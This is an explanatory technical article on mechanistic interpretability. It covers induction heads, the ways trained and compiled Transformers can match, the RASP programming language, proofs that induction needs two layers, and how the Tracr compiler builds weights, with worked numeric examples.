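# Induction heads and circuits in small Transformers, and whether trained weights resemble compiled programs

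## Transformers, circuits and what it would mean for trained weights to match a program

A Transformer is a kind of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are Transformers. A Transformer's predictions depend on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Gradient descent, rather than a programmer, usually sets these weights. It starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that improves the predictions on a body of data. The people who train the network don't choose the method it ends up using to make predictions.

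Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained model's method from its weights. For example, a small model might continue "a b c a" with "b". A two-line program could do the same by finding the earlier "a" and outputting the symbol that came after it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed two-layer Transformers, found components that follow this rule and named them induction heads. Other researchers start from the program. They write the rule in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to a Transformer's parts, and a compiler turns it into weights without any training. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe one such compiler, built at Google DeepMind, in *Tracr*.

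The trained model and the compiled model both answer "b". Do they contain the same small program, and would a programmer have laid it out the way gradient descent did? The answer depends on what counts as "the same", and defining that requires some technical background.

### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer splits the input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in toy tasks, single letters. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, a list of *d* numbers. In most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, *d* was 768.

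From then on, every position in the sequence carries a vector called the residual stream. The network alternates attention and feed-forward layers, and each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. At any depth, the stream is the embedding plus the sum of the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer can therefore read what any earlier layer added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it by adding its negative.

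Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Write *x* for the matrix that has one row per position, each row being the residual stream at that position. A head has four weight matrices and computes

A = softmax( (x W_Q)(x W_K)ᵀ / √d_k )

output = A x W_V W_O

The rows of x W_Q are the "queries", the rows of x W_K are the "keys", and d_k is their length (64 in the models just mentioned). The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives a score. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one: softmax(s)_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k). In a language model, a mask blocks all later positions, so information flows only forwards. If the final "a" in "a b c a" has scores of 0, 4, 0 and 0 against the four positions, the weights are about 0.95 for "b" and under 0.02 for each of the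 others, so the head's output there comes almost entirely from "b".

The four matrices enter the computation only as two products. The QK matrix, W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d_k, takes the streams at two positions and returns the score between them, so it determines where the head attends. The OV matrix, W_OV = W_V W_O, turns the stream at the attended position into the vector that the head adds at the current one, so it determines what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues built their method on this separation because it lets researchers study where a head attends and what it writes one at a time. Both products are *d* by *d* but have rank at most d_k, so a single head reads from and writes to only a low-dimensional subspace of the stream.

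Feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) act on each position separately. They compute σ(x W_1) W_2, where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The middle of the layer is typically four times *d* wide.

Most Transformers also apply layer normalization whenever a layer reads the stream. It subtracts the mean of the vector's *d* numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. This keeps the numbers in a range where training runs smoothly. A common variant, RMSNorm, does not subtract the mean. Tracr's compiled models have no normalization.

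After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. Because the stream is the sum of every component's output, multiplying a single head's output by the unembedding matrix shows how much that head directly raised the logit for "b". Normalization complicates this by introducing a scaling factor that varies with the input.

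### Circuits, ablation and superposition

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines it as a subgraph of the network's computation, with heads, feed-forward layers or smaller units as nodes and the routes that carry information between them as edges. For "a b c a", the textbook circuit is a pair of heads in successive layers, where the earlier head's output changes where the later head attends.

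The standard check on a proposed circuit is ablation. A researcher sets a component's output to zero, or replaces it with its average or its value on another input, and measures how the prediction changes. If the logit for "b" drops sharply, the behaviour depended on that component. If nothing changes, the component may be irrelevant, or a second head may be doing the same job. Zero can also be a value that the later layers never received in training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

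Superposition makes the stream even harder to read. A two-dimensional stream has room for two variables at right angles, but it can hold three if they point along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The variables then interfere, so storing a 1 in the first adds −0.5 to a readout along either of the other two directions. This interference may be acceptable if the variables are seldom active together, and it can be far smaller in a stream with hundreds of dimensions, where many directions are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Its main symptom, single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to represent each thing separately.

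### Five senses in which two models can match

| Sense | What has to agree | In the case of "a b c a" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same behaviour | The outputs, on every input in some stated range | Both models answer "b" |
| Same algorithm | The intermediate variables and the steps between them | Both find the earlier "a" and copy its successor |
| Same division of work | Which heads and layers carry out each step | Both use one head in layer 1 and one in layer 2 |
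| Same encoding | How the stream stores each intermediate variable | Both give "the previous token" its own set of directions |
| Same weights | The numbers in the matrices | Every entry is equal |

Having the same behaviour is the easiest kind of match to test and the least informative. Whether it holds also depends heavily on the stated range of inputs. A program that always copies the token two places before the current one outputs "b" on "a b c a", and it is right on every sequence that repeats with period three. But on "a b c d a" it outputs "c", while the matching rule gives "b".

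Even perfect agreement on every possible input does not determine which algorithm a model uses. For example, a model can check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once by sorting the list and comparing it with 1, 2, …, 10, or by looking for duplicates, since ten numbers from a vocabulary of ten with no repeats must include them all. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six solutions to this task as RASP Transformers, four that sort and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. All 600 models scored above 96% accuracy. Sun and Toneva then measured how well a linear map carries one model's internal activations onto another's, and scored pairs of groups by how similar they were on this measure, with a score near one meaning that it could not distinguish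 them. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The activations therefore reflected a difference in algorithm that the outputs did not show, and solutions could share an algorithm to a greater or lesser degree. The comparison was easier because Sun and Toneva had written the solutions themselves and knew which algorithm each model used.

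Nobody has that key for a trained model, and the evidence can fit too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny feed-forward network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR (output 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1). They searched its circuits exhaustively and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. The ambiguity grew with size: going from two to five units per hidden layer raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. It shrank when the same network had to learn several gates at once, at least up to four. This network was not a Transformer, and XOR is a very small task that may do little to constrain how a network computes it. Still, finding one circuit that works and one interpretation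 that fits it does not rule out the others.

To test whether a network implements a candidate program, researchers commonly replace one of the program's intermediate variables with the value it would have on a different input, and make the corresponding replacement inside the network. If the two outputs keep agreeing, they say that the network implements the program. The test needs a map saying which activations correspond to which variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network aligns with any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complicated. On a task that asks which of two named people receives an object, the paper's maps reached 100% agreement even with untrained language models that had random weights. A claim that a network and a program share the "same algorithm" is therefore meaningful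 only if the map is restricted, and most work requires it to be linear. That requirement is itself an assumption about encoding, so the two senses are harder to separate in experiments than in theory.

Matching a program's division of work is a stricter standard than matching its algorithm. Where a programmer writes one head to copy a token, training might spread the copying over three heads in two layers. The trained model would then run the same algorithm but divide the work differently.

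Trained and compiled models have the most obvious reason to differ in how they encode variables. Tracr gives every variable its own set of directions, at right angles to all the others. One of its example programs, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", compiles to a 14-dimensional residual stream, with twelve dimensions for the input and one for each of the two computed variables. Gradient descent does not require this separation. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction for separately trained networks, between "weak universality", which means convergence on the same algorithms, and "strong universality", which means convergence on the same internal representations. They judge that recurring attention patterns and circuits support the weak form. The strong form has less support, mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

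### Why nobody can compare the weights number by number

The seemingly strictest sense of a match, identical weights, is close to useless if taken literally, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it changes the weights but leaves the outputs exactly the same, so a model can fail to match a rotated copy of itself.

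In a simple example, the residual stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary is "a" and "b", and there is no normalization. The current token is "a", and one head puts all its attention on an earlier "b". The rotation maps (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.6).

| | Original | Rotated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding of "a" | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Embedding of "b" | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
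| OV matrix, row 1 | 0, 0 | 1.28, −0.96 |
| OV matrix, row 2 | 0, 2 | −0.96, 0.72 |
| What the head writes | (0, 2) | (−1.6, 1.2) |
| Stream afterwards | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Readout direction for "a" | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Readout direction for "b" | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Logits for "a" and "b" | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

The original OV matrix looks like something a person would write. Its one non-zero entry copies the b-coordinate and doubles it. The rotated matrix does the same thing with four unremarkable decimals. Someone who saw only the rotated model might well conclude that training had produced weights with no clear structure.

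In general, the stream can be rotated using a rotation matrix R (so that R Rᵀ is the identity). With vectors written as rows, every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by R on the right, and every matrix that reads from it is multiplied by Rᵀ on the left. The QK matrix reads from the stream on both sides, so it becomes Rᵀ W_QK R, and the attention scores don't change. Throughout the model, each R cancels with an Rᵀ before any nonlinear operation.

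Layer normalization complicates this. Dividing a vector by its length is harmless, because rotation preserves length (both streams in the table have length √5). Subtracting the mean does cause a problem, because it singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. With the learned scales at one and the offsets at zero, full layer normalization turns (1, 2) and (−1, 2) into the same vector, (−1, 1). The original model then gives logits of −1 and 1, and the rotated model gives 0.2 and 1.4. The learned scales cause similar trouble, because they act on individual coordinates. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) solves both problems by folding the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and the scales into the matrices that read from it. Only the division by length is left, and the paper proves that any rotation then leaves the network's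 output the same. Normalization still limits R to rotations and reflections, whereas any invertible matrix would work without it.

The argument holds up in a real network. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to every matrix of a 200-million-parameter language model whose normalization was compatible with rotation. The loss, initially about 3.02, changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

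In the same experiments, however, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of the standard model reached extreme values. If the coordinates were arbitrary in practice as well as in theory, none should stand out. Models trained with random rotations built into the stream learned just as well, so training did not need any coordinates to stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, the usual optimizer, which rescales its updates separately for each weight. A follow-up post on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward, gradient descent gives the same model it would have given without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. This complicates comparisons with compiled models,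 because a trained variable that lines up with one coordinate may look like a programmer's layout when it is a side effect of the optimizer.

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists several changes besides rotation that leave a network's function the same, including swapping complete heads within a layer, reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward layer, and scaling up a ReLU unit's input weights while scaling down its output weights. Twelve heads can be arranged in 479,001,600 different orders. Multiplying a head's W_V by any invertible matrix and its W_O by the inverse also leaves the head's output the same. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes from this that only the product of W_V and W_O can be identified from what the head does, which is a good reason to work with OV and QK matrices.

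A fair comparison has to use quantities that these transformations leave unchanged: logits, attention patterns, the effects of ablating a head, and the angles between the directions that hold different variables. The angles matter most for comparing how the models encode variables. If a trained model stores its variables in orthogonal directions that don't line up with the coordinate axes, its encoding differs from a compiled model's only by a rotation. But if it packs three variables into a plane at 120 degrees to each other, no rotation can give them the separate dimensions that Tracr would use, because rotation preserves angles.

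## What attention can compute: the RASP language and proofs about depth

A trained model can only match a program that a Transformer can run, which rules out much ordinary code. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't repeat a step until some condition holds, and its positions can exchange information only through attention. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language designed so that every program respects these limits.

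### The operations of RASP

A RASP program manipulates sequences of the same length as its input. It starts with two, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds the rest. Weiss and colleagues call these sequences s-ops (sequence operators) because each is technically a function that returns a sequence for any input.

| In RASP | What it does | Part of the Transformer |
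| --- | --- | --- |
| S-op | Holds one value at each position | Information in the residual stream |
| Elementwise operation | Computes a new value at each position from the values already there | Feed-forward layer |
| `select` | Compares every query with every key and returns a matrix of true and false, called a selector | A head's attention pattern |
| `aggregate` | Averages a sequence over the selected positions | The weighted average that a head outputs |

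Suppose the keys are 0, 1, 2, the queries are 1, 2, 3, and the comparison is "key less than query". The selector has one row per query, and `aggregate` averages a third sequence, here 10, 20, 30, over the positions selected in each row.

| Query | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Weights | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | true | false | false | 1, 0, 0 | 10 |
| 2 | true | true | false | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 15 |
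| 3 | true | true | true | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 20 |

An attention head does nearly the same thing if its QK matrix gives all the selected pairs the same high score and all the others a very low one. In RASP, as in a real head, each selection depends only on the two positions involved, so whether position 5 selects position 2 can't depend on what is at position 3.

The correspondence is loose in two places. When a row selects nothing, `aggregate` returns a default value such as 0, but softmax weights always sum to one, so a real head must attend somewhere harmless, such as a special token at the beginning of the sequence. Also, `aggregate` averages instead of adding, so counting takes an extra step. To count *w* selected positions, a head can attend equally to those positions and the beginning token, reading a 1 from the beginning token and a 0 from everywhere else. The average is 1/(*w* + 1),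 from which a feed-forward layer can recover *w*. RASP packages this as the operation `selector_width`. Applied to a selector that matches equal tokens, it turns "hello" into 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

### Induction in two steps

The induction rule takes three lines, in which the first argument of `select` supplies the keys and the second supplies the queries:

```
prev  = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
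match = select(prev, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <=)
out   = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

The first line fetches the previous token at every position. The other two lines select the positions whose previous token equals the current token and copy the token found there. The program runs on "a b c a" as follows.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | a | b | c | a |
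| `prev` | none | a | b | c |
| Positions whose `prev` equals this token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Those that are not in the future | none | none | none | 1 |
| `out` | none | none | none | b |

The program needs the condition `<=` because Weiss and colleagues modelled an encoder, a Transformer in which every position can attend to the whole input. Without it, the program would read the next token from the input at positions 0 to 2 instead of predicting it. A language model's mask imposes the condition automatically.

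In a Transformer, the first `aggregate` is a previous-token head and the second is an induction head. The second head matches against keys supplied by the first head's output, which is called K-composition.

"Induction" can mean different things when the current token has occurred several times. In "a b a b a c a", the earlier occurrences of "a" are followed by "b" twice and then by "c" once. The program above averages these successors, which gives two-thirds "b" and one-third "c" if each token has its own dimension. A rule that copies from the most recent match gives "c", and one that takes the most frequent successor gives "b".

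### From true and false to softmax

A selector is all or nothing, whereas softmax gives every position some weight. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, collect constructions that get around this. To fetch the previous token, one of them stores *j* and *j*² in the embedding of position *j*, so that a head at position *i* can assign the score

2(i − 1)j − j² = (i − 1)² − (j − (i − 1))²

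The score peaks at *j* = *i* − 1 and is at least 1 lower everywhere else. A softmax over the raw scores would put about 57% of the weight on the previous token. Multiplying every score by 10 raises that to about 99.99%.

Longer inputs need sharper attention because each additional position takes some of the weight. If the best score exceeds all others by γ, softmax weights over *n* positions differ from all-or-nothing weights by at most 2*n*e^(−γ) in total. A gap of log(8*N*), or about 9 for 1,000 tokens, keeps this difference below 1/4 for every length up to *N*, and a feed-forward layer can then round the result back to 0 or 1.

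In the matching step, if each token has its own dimension, the dot product between the current token and a stored previous token is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Adding a small bonus that grows with position makes the head attend most strongly to the most recent match, as long as the bonus is too small to rank a non-matching position above a matching one.

Builders of such models usually have each layer write only to empty dimensions, so the residual stream looks like a list of variables, each set once. Under this scheme, a head that looks up positions by number would need 1,000 dimensions to give each of 1,000 positions its own. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) instead uses nearly orthogonal vectors, a deliberate form of superposition, so the width grows only with the logarithm of the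 length. Overlapping directions in a trained model therefore don't rule out that it is running a tidy program.

### The dialects

Researchers have since defined several variants of RASP, mainly to make exact statements about particular kinds of attention.

| Dialect | Values at each position | Attention it models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RASP | Numbers, symbols, true or false | Equal weight on all selected positions, with no mask |
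| RASP-L | As in RASP, with fewer operations allowed | The same, restricted to the current and earlier positions |
| B-RASP | True or false only | All the weight on a single position |
| C-RASP | True or false, and whole-number counts | Softmax, spread evenly over the positions so far |

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced RASP-L for models that predict one token at a time, so the last value in the output sequence is the prediction. In *Transformers as Transducers* (2024), Strobl, Angluin and colleagues extended B-RASP to tasks that turn one sequence into another. Hard attention puts all the weight on a single position. It is easier to reason about than softmax, but a real model only approximates it.

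C-RASP avoids that approximation by relying on counts. A program can count the positions so far that satisfy some condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. For example, it can check that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as a string is read from left to right. A softmax head can count without sharpening. If it scores all positions equally, it returns the count divided by the number of positions so far, and dividing both sides of a comparison by the same number doesn't change which is larger. Yang and colleagues build most-frequent induction in much this way. After fetching previous tokens, the model counts each pair of adjacent tokens, and a feed-forward layer picks the most common successor. Researchers have also used RASP-L and C-RASP to conjecture which tasks trained models can extend to longer inputs.

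### Why one layer is not enough

Weiss and colleagues work out a program's depth from the dependencies between its operations. Each `aggregate` becomes a head in a layer after the ones that produce its inputs, so the induction program needs two layers with one head each. They specified only this layout, and Tracr later produced the weights. The number of layers in a program is only an upper bound on what the task needs, because a shallower program may exist. Their RASP program for sorting uses two layers, but one-layer Transformers that they trained on the task still averaged 99.0% accuracy. These models seemed to exploit the small alphabet by counting how often each token occurs. The program for reversing a sequence also uses two layers, and on that task removing one layer cut the Transformer's accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%.

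Showing that induction has no one-layer shortcut requires a proof that covers all possible weights. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) gave one in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, using communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together.

Suppose Alice holds a string of *k* bits, and Bob holds a number *i* and wants to know Alice's *i*-th bit. Alice doesn't know *i* and may send Bob only one message. The message must be at least *k* bits long. If it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would get the bit wrong for one of them when *i* is a position where they differ.

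Now suppose that some one-layer Transformer performs induction. Alice and Bob can use it to solve their problem. They lay out a sequence in which Bob's symbols alternate with Alice's bits, followed by a final "?". Bob writes "?" just before the bit he wants and 0 in his other places. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The earlier "?" is followed by 0, so the model's prediction after the last "?" is the bit Bob wants. Only one earlier token matches, so every version of induction gives the same prediction.

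Neither party can see the whole sequence, but with one layer they don't need to. At the final position, a head outputs

Σ_j exp(s_j) v_j / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The score s_j and value v_j depend only on the token at position *j*, the position itself, and the final "?", which both parties know. Each sum therefore splits into a part Alice can compute from her bits and a part Bob can compute from his symbols. Alice sends Bob a rounded summary of her part for each head. He combines it with his own part and runs the rest of the model to get his answer. With *h* heads, embedding dimension *m* and *p* bits of precision, her message is at most a constant times *hmp* bits. It must be at least *k* bits, and the sequence has *n* = 2*k* + 1 tokens, so *hmp* must grow at least in proportion to *n*.

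The argument fails for a model with two layers. After the first layer, the stream at each of Alice's positions may hold a copy of the symbol that Bob wrote just before it, and she can't compute her part of the sum without it. A previous-token head makes this copy. Two-layer constructions need only a constant number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows as log *n*, so a one-layer model has to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one.

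Adding a feed-forward layer after the attention doesn't help the one-layer model, since the proof already allows any function to turn the attention output into a prediction. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that one layer, with a width that grows as log *n*, can retrieve a token by its position, for example returning the token at position 17 when the input ends in the number 17. Induction is harder because it requires finding a token by what came before it.

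The theorem is weaker for models of ordinary size. A layer with 12 heads, width 768 and 16-bit numbers has an *hmp* of about 147,000, so this argument rules out induction in such a layer only for sequences of hundreds of thousands of tokens. On shorter sequences, a one-layer model might in principle be large enough to perform induction.

### Longer matches and longer chains

A single matching token is often a poor predictor of the next token. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) studies induction heads of order *k*, which attend to positions where the previous *k* tokens match the last *k* tokens of the input. Researchers have found four quite different layouts for this task.

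| Layers | Heads in the first layer | How the model collects *k* tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | *k* | One head for each distance back |
| A number that grows as log *k* | 1 | Each layer doubles the span that a position has information about |
| 3 | 1 | Weighted sums, with layer normalization |
| 2 | 1 | One weighted sum, with a feed-forward layer deriving the other |

A head gives each token three times the weight of the token after it, so the weighted sum records the tokens' order, much as place value does for digits. With *k* = 2 and one dimension each for "a" and "b", the window "a b" becomes (0.75, 0.25) and "a a" becomes (1, 0). A plain dot product is a bad test of whether two windows are equal, because "a b" scores 0.625 against itself and 0.75 against "a a". Dividing each vector by its length, which layer normalization can do, changes these scores to 1 and 0.95, so the identical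 window now scores higher.

The matching head needs two such sums, one for the tokens before each position and one shifted to include the current token. Rajaraman and colleagues use one layer for each sum and a third for matching. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) saves a layer by having the feed-forward block remove the oldest token from the first sum and add the current one. Packing *k* tokens together requires roughly *k* extra bits of precision per parameter. Without normalization and feed-forward layers, the savings seem to disappear. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that if the first layer's attention depends only on position, a two-layer attention-only model can't form an order-*k* induction head with *k* − 3 or fewer heads in that layer.

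Feed-forward layers also help when a match doesn't have to be exact. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses them to approximate general measures of similarity between stretches of text, whereas ordinary induction needs only attention. So even the hand-built constructions don't share a single "induction program" that a trained model could resemble. The four layouts in the table divide the work of the same task in different ways, and the weighted sums encode the tokens quite differently from a list of separate variables.

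A Transformer can also apply induction repeatedly. In "b c a b d a", the final "a" leads back to the "b" after the earlier "a", and that "b" leads back to the "c" after the first "b". Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough for *k* such hops, because later layers can combine two chains into one twice as long. They also prove that efficient models need depth proportional to log *k*, assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computation. When they trained models with two to six layers, each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops the model could learn, up to 16 hops with six layers. The attention patterns closely matched intermediate steps of the construction in the proof. However, each model had trained on every number of hops from 0 to 16, which may have encouraged it to compute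 these intermediate steps.

That agreement is a result about training, and no one could have predicted it from the proofs alone. The proofs establish which programs a Transformer's weights can and can't hold, but not which of the possible programs gradient descent will find. Training can also succeed where no construction is known. Rajaraman and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer, and the models learned order-4 patterns at a time when the known two-layer constructions needed *k* heads. *What One Cannot, Two Can* presented its construction the following year. That paper also proves that gradient descent can find an induction head of order 1, but the proof fixes most of the weights by hand and assumes that the feed-forward block already works. Gradient descent then learns only how far back the first layer attends and, in a separate stage, how sharply the second layer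 attends.

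## How Tracr turns a program into Transformer weights

The constructions in the last section show that suitable weights exist, and Tracr fills in the matrices automatically. It computes every weight directly, as DeepMind explains in the compiler's documentation, so anyone who opens a compiled model can look up what each weight is for.

Lindner and colleagues explain the compiler with a program named `frac_prevs`, which gives the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

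```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On "xacx" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

### Encodings and the beginning-of-sequence token

A RASP variable has one value at each position, but the residual stream holds vectors, so the programmer has to choose an encoding. A categorical variable, the default, gets one dimension for each value it can take. Its vector is "one-hot", with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the value itself. For example, if the positions run from 0 to 4, position 3 is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) in the categorical encoding and 3 in the numerical one.

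The encoding limits what an attention head can do with a variable. Tracr requires keys and queries to be categorical so that the QK matrix can list which pairs of values match. The values a head averages are easier to handle as numbers. The average of 1 and 0 is 1/2, which is what `frac_prevs` needs. But the average of the one-hot vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (1/2, 1/2), which doesn't represent any value. Tracr therefore lets a head carry categorical values only if the head never attends to more than one position.

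Every input must also begin with BOS ("beginning of sequence"), the special token that a head attends to when its selector selects nothing. According to DeepMind's documentation, a row that selects nothing would otherwise act like a row that selects everything, since softmax spreads its weight evenly over equal scores. Tracr gives selected pairs a score of 1, BOS 1/2 and all other pairs 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. Any selected position then scores 50 more than BOS, which leaves BOS with at most e^(−50) of the weight, or about 10^(−22). If the selector selects nothing, BOS scores 50 more than every other position and gets almost all the weight.

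### The six steps

Tracr first traces the program into a graph. Each operation becomes a node, with arrows from the nodes whose results it uses. In `frac_prevs`, `tokens` leads to `is_x`, `indices` leads to `prevs`, and both `is_x` and `prevs` lead to the output.

The compiler then works out which values each variable can take, because a one-hot encoding uses one dimension per value. The number of values is always finite, since the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length before compiling. With a vocabulary of "x" and "y" and a maximum length of three, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr finds these values with simple rules that include every value that can occur, but may also include some that never do. This step also limits the input length of every compiled model, even if the program itself would work at any length, because a model compiled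 for five positions, for example, has no dimension for a sixth.

In the third step, Tracr translates each node separately into a piece of a Transformer. It writes these pieces in Craft, an intermediate language that Lindner and colleagues compare to assembly language. Craft does linear algebra with named dimensions. A matrix entry might map `is_x` to `frac_prevs`, for example, rather than row 7 to column 1, so the compiler can build each piece without knowing where its variables will end up in the final residual stream.

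Elementwise operations become feed-forward layers, and the design depends on the encoding:

| Input | How the feed-forward layer computes the result |
| --- | --- |
| One categorical variable | A lookup table with an entry for each value |
| Two categorical variables | A lookup table with a hidden unit for each pair of values |
| One numerical variable | Buckets, with an output value for each |

For `is_x`, the table is a weight of 1 from the dimension for "x" and 0 from the dimensions for other tokens. A table for two variables needs one hidden unit for each pair of values. If *u* and *v* are the coordinates for the two values in a pair, the unit computes ReLU(*u* + *v* − 1), which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Two variables with ten values each therefore need 100 hidden units.

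A pair of ReLU units can form each sharp edge of a bucket. The difference ReLU(*s*(*x* − *t*) + 1) − ReLU(*s*(*x* − *t*)) is 0 well below the threshold *t* and 1 above it, and a larger *s* makes the step steeper. The possible inputs are known in advance, so Tracr can place the edges between them. When it does, the layer computes the function exactly at those inputs and approximates it elsewhere.

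Each selector becomes a QK matrix, and the `aggregate` that uses it becomes an OV matrix.

The fourth step assigns these pieces to layers. A Transformer alternates attention and feed-forward layers, and each piece must come after the pieces that compute its inputs. Finding the smallest model that satisfies these constraints is a hard combinatorial problem, so Tracr places each piece according to the longest chain of operations leading up to it and then merges layers where it can. The resulting model is correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary. Pieces that don't depend on each other can share a layer. For example, one of the paper's programs calls `frac_prevs` twice to subtract the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening brackets, but it compiles to the same number of layers as a single call.

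Tracr next builds the residual stream by placing the variables' dimensions side by side. Each variable keeps its dimensions throughout the network, even in layers that don't use it. Finally, the compiler writes out the weights, combining parallel heads into one attention layer and parallel tables into one feed-forward layer. It also splits each QK and OV matrix into the separate query, key, value and output matrices that a standard implementation uses.

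The standard implementation has to leave out layer normalization because compiled weights rely on exact values in the residual stream. Suppose each layer of `frac_prevs` only divided the vectors it reads by their length. Once the model has computed `is_x`, the stream at the first "x" of "xacx" contains four 1s and the stream at "a" contains three, so the 1s would shrink to 0.50 and 0.58. At "a", the head should attend equally to "x" and "a", with a score of 100 for each. The scores would instead be about 29 and 33, and softmax would put roughly 99% of the weight on "a". Division by length therefore interferes with the numbers a compiler has set, although Section 1 described it as harmless because it doesn't interfere with rotations.

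### `frac_prevs` on "xacx"

With a vocabulary of "a", "b", "c" and "x" and a maximum length of five, the model has 14 dimensions. Six are for tokens (the four letters, BOS and a padding token), five are for positions, and one always holds a 1, which the layers use as a constant. `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are numerical and take one dimension each. The final stream looks like this, with the one-hot variables written as their values:

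| Variable | Dimensions | BOS | x | a | c | x | Written by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `tokens` | 6 | BOS | x | a | c | x | Embedding |
| `indices` | 5 | none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Embedding |
| `one` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Embedding |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Feed-forward layer 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Attention layer 2 |

The model has four layers, two of which do nothing. Tracr's Transformers always begin with an attention layer, but the program needs a feed-forward layer first to compute `is_x`, so attention layer 1 is idle. Feed-forward layer 2 is idle because the attention layer before it has already produced the answer.

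All the communication between positions happens in attention layer 2, which has one head. Its QK matrix has 14 × 14 = 196 entries, of which 16 are non-zero. Fifteen of them hold 100 and connect each position to itself and to the earlier ones. The last holds 50 and connects `one` to BOS. For the query at "c" (position 2), this gives:

| Key | BOS | x | a | c | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
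| Score | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Weight | about 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | about 0 |
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The OV matrix has a single non-zero entry, a 1 that maps `is_x` to `frac_prevs`. At "c", the head therefore adds 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3 to the `frac_prevs` dimension and leaves the other dimensions unchanged.

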